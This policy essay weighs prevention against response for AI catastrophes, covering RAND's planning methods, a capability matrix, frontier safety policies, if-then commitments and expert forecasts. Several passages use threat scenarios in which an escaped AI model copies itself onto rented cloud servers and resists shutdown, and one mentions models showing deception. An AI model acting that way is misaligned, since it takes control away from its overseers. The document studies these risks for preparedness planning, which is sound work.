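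RAND used the method to help a water agency in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on much more groundwater and recycled water, but did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures up to 2030. In 120 of them, costs were at least 20% above the agency's best estimate, which RAND counted as failure. Of the six uncertain factors, three in combination led to the high costs: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it seeping into the aquifers, and larger-than-expected effects of climate change on imported water.

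The agency could cut the failures to about 30 by keeping its near-term plan, checking supply and demand every five years, and correcting course if the gap grew too large. The version it chose also added more recycling and water storage, and failed in 25. The agency also won support from customers who doubted climate change. They did not have to agree on the odds of a drier future to see that the revised plan would work better in one.

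### A matrix of AI crises

Planners have no comparable computer model of how an AI crisis would unfold. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) proposed using expert ratings instead of simulations.

Mengesha and colleagues object to risk registers, official lists of threats that governments usually rank by likelihood and impact. The assessment behind Britain's register leaves out risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year. They think this excludes the kind of new and uncertain danger that advanced AI presents. They argue that planners can learn more by imagining, for example, that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented cloud computers. Planners can then work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need if this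 happened today.

Mengesha and colleagues cover four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyberattack. To vary the scenarios within each class, they use three two-way distinctions, which give eight combinations. For loss of control, the distinctions are whether few or many actors have the AI capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun improving itself. For biological attacks, they are whether someone intends the outcome, whether the person using the AI has authority to use it that way, and again whether few or many actors have the capability. The other two classes use similar distinctions, including whether a human approves the crucial action. The planned matrix has 28 scenarios, four fewer than the 32 possible combinations. Where several scenarios fit the same combination, they prefer the more severe.

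Mengesha and colleagues define a capability as something a government can do to a particular target, such as "contain" applied to computing power. There are 65 capabilities, so the full matrix has 65 × 28 = 1,820 cells. For each cell, raters answer three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and then give two scores from 1 to 3. Each scenario also has a severity score.

| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
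| Applicable (A) | The scenario creates a need for the capability |
| Deployable (D) | A generally competent government could improvise it in time, without specific preparation |
| Necessary (N) | It has no realistic substitute, and the response fails without it |
| Effectiveness (E) | From 1 (no different from doing nothing) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis) |
| Externalities (X) | From 1 (costs only money and effort) to 3 (does harm that lasts for years, or that falls on people who faced little of the danger) |
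| Severity of the scenario (S) | 1 is national or systemic, 2 is a global catastrophe, 3 is existential |

Timing affects these answers. Raters judge effectiveness at the earliest moment when a well-meaning government that already had the capability would know to use it and could reach the target. They judge whether the government could improvise the capability at the last moment before delay makes it less effective or more harmful.

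A government then applies a decision rule to the ratings. For a "no-regret" choice, planners count the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, at least partly effective and not severely harmful (A = yes, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2). For an "insurance" choice, they count the global or existential catastrophes in which the capability is necessary and at least partly effective (N = yes, E ≥ 2, S ≥ 2).

### Two rules, two choices

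A small matrix with invented ratings shows how the rules can disagree. N marks a capability that is necessary in that scenario.

| Capability | Regional blackout (S = 1) | Attack freezes banks (S = 1) | Stolen model attacks infrastructure worldwide (S = 2) | Model copies itself and resists shutdown (S = 3) | No-regret count | Insurance count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a lead agency | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | E2, X1, N | 4 | 1 |
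| Restoring systems from backups | E3, X1, N | E3, X1, N | E2, X1 | E1, X1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cutting off computing power | Not applicable | Not applicable | E3, X3, N | E3, X3, N | 0 | 2 |

A government following the no-regret rule would first name a lead agency, because that helps in all four scenarios and does no harm. A government following the insurance rule would first acquire the power to cut off computing. That power scores zero under the no-regret rule, because shutting down data centres on such a scale would do severe harm. The insurance rule doesn't limit externalities, so a government could acquire a power that its leaders would be afraid to use.

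The choice also depends on what counts as the worst case. Mengesha and colleagues reported their results using a stricter version of insurance that counts only existential scenarios. Under that version, the lead agency and the computing cut-off in this example would tie at one each.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues have so far rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves. They treat the results as an illustration of the method. The pattern is still useful because no one else has compared so many government capabilities across these four threats.

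Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule, so a government could start on them before deciding how much weight to give the worst cases. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators already exist, both of which should cost little.

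The ranking changed when they counted only capabilities that would alter the course of a crisis (E = 3). Mobilising institutions then passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems passed in 32%, the highest share. Mobilising institutions would therefore help in many crises but rarely change their course.

The raters thought a government would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance because it could not improvise them in time. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Existing institutions can apparently handle part of the response to biological attacks and cyberattacks. This suggests that the overlap DHS found among conventional disasters may not extend as far to an escaped model or an AI-assisted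 coup.

Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them may in effect have nothing. If each of the 12 independently had a 90% chance of being ready, all 12 would be ready only 28% of the time (0.9¹²).

This finding is a problem for the ranking, because a government that ranks capabilities one at a time could spend years acquiring the top few and still fail in a loss of control because it lacked the rest. The rating rules also make each capability look more useful by itself than it is, since raters assume that the later steps it depends on, such as repair after containment, are already in place. The figure of 12 is based on so few ratings that a larger study may not reproduce it. If it does, governments preparing for a loss of control would do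 better to choose whole packages of capabilities than to work down a list.

### Where probabilities come back

Mengesha and colleagues concede that their matrix is not neutral. If planners weight every scenario equally, the mix of scenarios becomes a hidden weighting, but adding explicit weights brings back the predictions they wanted to avoid.

Suppose planners give each scenario a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and score each capability by the total weight of the scenarios in which it passes the rule. Counting scenarios gives the same ranking as setting every weight to 1/n, where n is the number of scenarios. In the small matrix, counting gives each of the four scenarios a weight of 25%, as if they were equally likely.

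Another rule, which Mengesha and colleagues call "load-bearing", shows how much this can matter. For each capability, planners count every scenario, however severe, in which it is necessary and at least partly effective. In the small matrix, restoring systems and cutting off computing tie at two scenarios each. Adding a second blackout puts restoring systems ahead, while adding a second escaped model favors the computing cut-off. The choice of the fifth scenario therefore decides the result, even though nobody has assigned a probability. Mengesha and colleagues answer that their distinctions at least make such choices visible, and that another team could draw the scenarios differently. That is an advantage over picking scenarios by hand, though their preference for the more severe cases is also a weighting.

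The American scenarios clearly had this problem. Twelve of the 15 were terrorist attacks, so equal weights would give terrorism 80% of the total. Floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, did not appear. DHS replied that it already had plenty of experience with natural disasters, and that the council had left out events the country had well-tested responses for. It had focused on consequences because the probability of terrorism was so uncertain. But some state and local officials told GAO they doubted the scenarios were a suitable basis for planning.

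Since 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to every type of emergency, the bias probably did limited damage to the list itself. It mattered more when officials had to decide which gaps to fill first. GAO could not see how DHS would set priorities across the country after choosing scenarios without regard to their probability. DHS had only postponed the probability estimates, because in its plan for the next stage it told states to rank their needs by several factors, including probability and cost-benefit analysis.

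According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System*, a new directive later replaced the one behind the 15 scenarios and modified the planning method. In the later system, as Wasil and colleagues describe it, officials first identify and assess risk, then estimate what capabilities they need. This does not require a precise probability. One of the questions in the national assessment is which "realistic" threats would be hardest for the country to manage.

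Words such as "realistic" and "plausible" still contain a judgement about likelihood. In *Practicing Uncertainty*, Samimian-Darash studied Turning Point, an annual Israeli exercise that involves every government ministry. An official who wrote its scenarios told her that each one was "not a prophecy, it's a decision". But he also said that he looked for a serious and reasonable case and avoided the worst one. Calling a case unreasonable means judging it too unlikely to prepare for. British officials make the same kind of judgement, but with a stated number, when they exclude anything below one in 100,000 a year. Lakoff noted in his SSRC essay that preparedness experts also like to say disaster is "not a question of if, but when", which, taken literally, puts its probability at 100% without giving a date.

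People also start asking about the odds when preparation has drawbacks for them. After Dark Winter and the anthrax letters of 2001, the Bush administration offered smallpox vaccine to paramedics and public health workers. *Time of Emergency*, an interview (Lakoff, D'Orsi and Falconieri 2021), discusses why very few accepted. The workers worried more about the vaccine's side effects than about an attack. Without an estimate of the probability of an attack, officials could justify stockpiling the vaccine more easily than they could persuade a healthy nurse to take it.

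Robust Decision Making handles the problem more openly, because analysts vary the probability along with their other assumptions. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a law under which the government shared insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. RAND tested whether renewal would save taxpayers money under thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. Two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much compensation a future Congress would give uninsured property owners. The analysts started from a commercial estimate of the likelihood and worked out how far it could be wrong before the answer changed. Renewal saved money over a wide range of assumptions. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing.

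This is close to the break-even test, since both require officials to judge only whether the probability is above or below a threshold. The two traditions also share a history. *Enacting catastrophe* (Collier, 2008) traces the practice of acting out imagined disasters from civil defence planning in the 1940s to later models of natural hazards and terrorism risk, which experts use to estimate the likelihood and consequences of catastrophes.

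Planners can leave probabilities out of one kind of decision, where an action passes the no-regret test in every scenario. Naming a lead agency does so in the small matrix, so it gets the top score whatever weights anyone chooses, and it is worth doing if it is cheap. Much of the coordination that ranked highest in the pilot may be of this kind.

Containment is harder to justify this way. A power to shut down data centres could be decisive in the worst cases, but it would be of little use in ordinary ones and could do serious damage if officials used it by mistake. Whether a government should acquire it depends on how much weight the worst cases deserve. Mengesha and colleagues also leave open when a government should invest in capabilities it may never need. If a capability takes years to build, deciding when to invest requires a forecast of how soon the danger could arrive.

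## The case for putting prevention first

The power to shut down data centres helps only if a shutdown can still stop the harm. People who put prevention first think a shutdown would come too late in the worst AI catastrophes. If an AI system took permanent control, or an engineered disease killed nearly everyone, there might be nobody left who could run a recovery.

Such a catastrophe would also leave no chance to learn from it. Emergency agencies usually improve after a disaster, once they can see what went wrong. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that institutions in fields such as nuclear safety learned to coordinate through decades of practice, and that AI may cause harm too severe and too fast for institutions to learn that way. Mengesha sees this as a reason to write response plans early, but it is at least as good a reason to prevent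 the first disaster.

Prevention also has a practical advantage because only a few companies build the most capable models. Inspecting those companies should be easier than protecting every hospital, bank and power grid that an attacker could use a model to strike.

### Building codes for AI

Zhang and colleagues prefer fire-resistant building codes to fire escapes, and they propose frontier safety policies as the AI equivalent of those codes. They fit these policies into the first two of China's four emergency phases. In the first phase, prevention and preparedness, developers choose thresholds and safeguards, so they have already decided what to do when a model crosses a threshold. Regular testing belongs to the second phase, monitoring and early warning.

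They recommend that Chinese regulators register a generative AI model only if its developer has such a policy and the model passes tests for catastrophic risks. The policy should name several thresholds beyond the model's current abilities, so that the developer has a plan before the model reaches them.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and 12 companies had one by December 2025. Another eight had promised at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one but had not done so. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these policies work mainly for dangers that people can anticipate and test for.

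### A threshold instead of a date

Frontier safety policies rely on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specific measure if a specific danger sign appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise someone on building a chemical or biological weapon. The danger sign, or "tripwire", is the ability to give a malicious person a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10%) of making and releasing a weapon that causes catastrophic damage. He imagines this person having a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If a model has this ability, its developer may release it only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists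 are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both must not deploy the model or even keep it.

Nobody has to predict when a model will reach the tripwire. Someone who expects it next year, and so expects strict safeguards soon, can accept the same commitment as someone who thinks it will never happen and expects to pay for little more than tests.

The tests are difficult to design. Ideally, researchers would give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model, but they cannot do this. They can substitute a harmless microbe, but such studies are slow and expensive, so most tests just ask the model questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly is unlikely to be able to replace an expert adviser, but doing well doesn't show that a model can. Karnofsky therefore suggests that developers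 leave a buffer by acting when a model seems close to the tripwire.

If-then commitments still require estimates of probability. The tripwire in the example includes a probability, and choosing safeguards requires some view of how much harm a model with that ability would do. To avoid a pause, a company also has to forecast when its model will reach the tripwire. If securing the model's weights takes two years and the company starts only at the tripwire, it will have to pause for two years. But a wrong forecast leads to a delay rather than an unsafe release, as long as the company keeps its promise.

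Karnofsky thinks these commitments suit risks that people can feasibly prevent. Where harm builds up through many small incidents, he thinks it may be better to watch for problems and react.

### The same danger, different thresholds

Each developer chooses its own thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares the policies of three leading companies as they stood in spring 2026.

| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
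|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons (lower threshold) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm "at severe scale" | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks, adding expected harm "at severe scale" | Two thresholds, the lower of which includes automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
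| Automated AI research | Doubles the rate of AI progress | Makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The lower thresholds for biological weapons are similar, but the difference on cyberattacks had practical effects in April 2026. Evaluators tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classified its model as "High" risk, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Claude Mythos Preview triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy because the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so any precautions Anthropic took against hackers came from outside the policy.

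The thresholds for AI research look just as different, but two of them may be nearly equivalent. AI makes 15 months of progress in three months at five times its normal speed, and 24 months of progress in a year at twice its normal speed. Both are 12 months more than usual. The paper therefore proposes a common minimum threshold of five times the normal speed for at least three months. On Anthropic's benchmark index, Mythos Preview represented progress at about 2.7 times the earlier rate.

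Even with common thresholds, test results would still be hard to compare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a review in which no developer's model report met a standard set of criteria for describing chemical and biological tests.

### When rivals do not stop

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The policy had some success. To comply, the company developed better filters for dangerous requests about biology and chemistry, and in May 2025 it activated stricter protections as a precaution.

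When Anthropic dropped the promise to pause on 24 February 2026, it said that thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

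The company's main argument was that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. If one of them halves its risk, that falls only to 4.4%, and the total could rise if customers move to a less careful rival.

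Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, ties delays to what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon match a highly capable model it is building, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are as good. But if a careless rival is close behind, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety, Anthropic commits only to "strongly consider" pausing.

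Karnofsky expected this problem in 2024, when he suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause letting a developer stop complying if someone outside the system was close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's revision goes further. Its promise to delay takes effect only when the company has evidence that its rivals are behind or careful, whereas a promise with an escape clause holds until the developer sees a threatening rival. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell where its rivals stand.

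According to Zhang and colleagues, a policy director at METR, which evaluates AI models, told *Time* that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that this has already happened. Its author thinks that someone writing tripwires in 2020 would have included signs of deception, which AI models have since shown, and that developers should act as if they had made those commitments.

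### A ban on superintelligence

A government can bind all the developers in its territory, which partly solves the problem of competition. The most far-reaching American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and unveiled on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

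*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the bill's sponsors (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban both kinds and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, because an American ban alone would not stop foreign developers.

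Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. On 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their plans, two other members of the House introduced a much milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for the safe use of AI agents, Common Dreams reported.

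The ban's first definition could cover systems already in use. OpenAI also released Astra on 3 September, and its president said the system might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A ban could therefore have large and immediate costs, so the break-even test applies again. If the ban cost $500 billion a year in lost benefits and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the ban would have to lower the annual chance of catastrophe by at least half a percentage point. Supporters could reply that human extinction would be far worse than a $100 trillion loss. But if they treat the loss as infinite, any reduction in the odds would justify any cost, and the test could not help them choose between a ban and a milder law.

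### What 24 experts thought would work

Experts have doubts about strict laws as well as milder ones. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts judge the same questions over several rounds. In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might lead developers to reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

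The experts were unsure whether most of the categories were desirable or feasible, and they became more sceptical about feasibility by the end. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the two most promising categories, and that mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were the least promising. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

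These are opinions about what is desirable and practical, and the study did not measure how much any policy would reduce the risk. A measure could rank low because Congress would never pass it, even if it would work well. The experts also answered a year before Anthropic weakened its voluntary commitments, and some might now trust voluntary standards less. The results are a problem for people who want prevention to come first, because the experts saw the least promise in the measures that could bind every developer. The study doesn't show that responding to a catastrophe would work better, since it compared only ways of making one less likely.

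### Halving the risk or doubling the response

The formula behind the break-even test can also compare prevention with response. If q is the chance that prevention fails and a catastrophe follows, the expected loss is

qL(1 − r).

As before, L is the loss and r is the share of it that a response averts. Suppose q is 1%, L is $1 trillion and r is 20%.

| Change | q | r | Expected loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
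| None | 1% | 20% | $8 billion | None |
| Halve the chance that prevention fails | 0.5% | 20% | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Double the share averted | 1% | 40% | $6 billion | $2 billion |
| Do both | 0.5% | 40% | $3 billion | $5 billion |

Halving q saves twice as much as doubling r in this example, and it saves more than doubling r whenever r starts below one-third. Doing both saves less than the sum of the separate savings, because a good response prevents less expected harm when catastrophes are rarer.

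The case for prevention is strongest when no response could reduce the damage, as when everyone dies. The share of damage averted, r, is then zero however much is spent on response, while halving the probability of catastrophe, q, still halves the expected loss. But r can also be zero because nobody has prepared. In that case, a first plan that averts 10% of the damage would save $1 billion in this example. Whether preparation could raise r for a loss of control depends partly on whether responders would have time to act.

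The table also leaves out cost. Halving q might be far more expensive than doubling r, so a government needs to know what its next $100 million would achieve. Suppose that companies have already taken the cheapest precautions, and another $100 million would lower q only from 1% to 0.99%. That would save $80 million. If the same money spent on a barely funded response system raised r from 20% to 22%, it would save $200 million. The next dollar is better spent on prevention if it would cut q by a larger percentage than it would cut 1 − r, the share of the damage that a response fails to avert. In this example, the $100 million would cut q by 1% or 1 − r by 2.5%.

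Mengesha makes a similar argument in words, accepting that prevention still dominates the calculation for existential risks but suggesting that extra effort may now achieve more in response. Even prevention that is 99% reliable is unlikely to contain every failure in a complex system, and institutions have done little to plan for the failures that remain. The argument is plausible because the first steps in a neglected field are often cheap. But it applies to catastrophes that people can survive and respond to, so it gives no reason to move money away from preventing extinction if r cannot rise above zero there.

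### Who pays for a response

Markets are unlikely to provide enough response capacity because it is a public good. It benefits many people who do not pay for it, while the costs fall on the few organisations that slow down their work or keep staff on standby. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on an emergency plan that would reduce expected damage by $100 million, but only $5 million of that saving would be its own. The developer would expect to lose $5 million on the plan, even though society as a whole would gain $90 million. Mengesha adds that companies dislike committing to detailed plans because vague ones leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

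Responding to a catastrophe is a public good. That justifies public spending or regulation, but it does not favour response over prevention, because prevention is a public good too. Anthropic gave much the same reason for refusing to pause alone. Mengesha's case for response therefore rests mainly on how little of it exists. Developers already have some reason to prevent disasters that people would trace to their own models, but less reason to prepare for one that starts with a competitor.

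Mengesha proposes using if-then commitments for response too. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would tell a public authority what they would do in particular crises, what would trigger each action and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might put up bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act.

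Sharing plans could also help with prevention. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change, in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When they did not know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Mengesha argues that uncertainty made each player expect less from the others. AI developers face a similar problem when they cannot tell from tests whether a model has become dangerous. Knowing how their rivals would respond might make them more willing to slow down.

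### Whether preparing breeds complacency

Some supporters of prevention may worry that a good emergency plan would make people less careful. Economists call this moral hazard. A government with a well-trained response team might approve a riskier model, or a company might spend less on safeguards because it expects the authorities to deal with any escape.

In the formula, doubling r from 20% to 40% lowers the expected loss from $8 billion to $6 billion. Complacency would cancel that gain only if it raised q by at least a third, from 1% to 1.33%. For a catastrophe with r stuck at zero, however, the response team cannot offset any increase in q. A team that works well against cyberattacks could therefore do harm overall if it made officials relax about a loss of control.

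Mengesha warns of a related danger, that a registry of plans could create "false confidence" if organisations treated filing a plan as sufficient preparation. Some might also file detailed plans they could not carry out or did not intend to follow. The warning concerns a proposed scheme and does not show that earlier preparedness programmes led people to neglect prevention.

Anthropic weakened a preventive commitment when it dropped its promise to pause. It cited competition, ambiguous tests, safeguards it could not achieve alone and a political climate hostile to regulation. It did not mention any improvement in governments' ability to respond. One company's public explanation is weak evidence, but it suggests that competition threatens prevention more immediately than complacency does.

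Trust in prevention can also make people complacent about response. Mengesha thinks frontier safety policies implicitly assume that prevention will succeed, so companies that rely on them may neglect to plan for failure. A government could reduce both kinds of complacency by judging prevention and response separately. For example, it could refuse to count an emergency team as a reason to approve a model if the team could not contain the harm in question.

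## How well AI catastrophe can be forecast

Some forecasts of AI catastrophe have deadlines as late as 2100, so nobody can score them for decades. Until then, researchers can check how closely informed people agree on the odds and how well those people have predicted smaller events whose outcomes are now known.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had 169 people estimate the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They were either experts in those fields or "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process, with rewards for accurate predictions and for written arguments that improved other people's predictions. Because nobody could yet score a forecast for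 2100, FRI also rewarded participants for guessing one another's answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in July 2023, with a summary in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A catastrophe meant, roughly, the death of a tenth of humanity.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
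| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests that their answers reflected their general outlook as well as evidence about AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate barely narrowed the gap between the two sides, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon embarrass them. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

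Other explanations are possible. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out before the end. Some participants later complained that they had to argue through slow written comments, when a call might have revealed the source of a disagreement.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("1 in how many?") instead of a percentage, their estimates were six orders of magnitude lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities, but the tournament did not test this.

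### How the short-range forecasts turned out

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did.

| What AI achieved | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
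| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better here, but that is a weak reason to trust their estimate of a 3% chance of extinction over the superforecasters' 0.38%. Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the groups were about equally accurate. More importantly, a participant's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous that person thought AI was.

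Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but still did not beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. A formula that always predicts no change would score well on questions about catastrophes until the first one occurred, which it would fail to predict.

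### Slow progress and rapid progress

FRI now runs a standing panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes as 339 experts who make forecasts every month. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

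| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress, and a mistake about its speed would change the estimated chance of catastrophe. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that, in an earlier round, the panel's experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. If every other outcome is treated as slow progress, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or about 3.8%. If rapid progress had a 60% chance, the figure would be 6.8%.

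Even a large error about the speed of progress would therefore raise the estimate by less than a factor of two, while estimates in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of 100 or more. Most of the disagreement seems to be about what very capable AI would do once it existed, and better predictions of test scores would not resolve that.

### What 272 experts estimated

A different kind of panel gave much higher estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, out of a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought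 each level was by 2030.

The experts did this for a world with no new measures against AI risks and again for one in which governments and companies took "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps. These are their average probabilities of catastrophic harm for six of the risks.

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
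| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. All 24 stayed above 5% even with pragmatic measures. Adding these figures together could count the same event more than once, because the risks overlap.

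The results depend heavily on what counts as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. The financial threshold is low. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so an expert who added up five years of losses could reach $100 billion without imagining any single disaster. Saeri and colleagues had started at $10 billion and raised the threshold because some harms already exceeded that every year.

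FRI's panel was much less pessimistic about a similar question. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it came, would come by 2031. Multiplying these gives roughly 15% by 2031. That is lower than the Delphi panel's figure for weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though the Delphi panel's threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Some of the difference is because the Delphi experts could count gradual and intangible harms. Other likely causes, according to Saeri and colleagues, are that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that the Delphi experts rated the subjects they had chosen to work on.

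The published margins of error can make the experts seem to agree more than they did. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average, and individual experts differed far more. Saeri and colleagues say the experts diverged sharply on how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks with no past cases, such as misaligned AI. The study also does not clearly rank the most severe risks, since the five with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

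### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argued this in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They do not mind researchers or companies making these forecasts. But they think a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by forbidding the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept, and that no existing estimate of extinction risk provides one.

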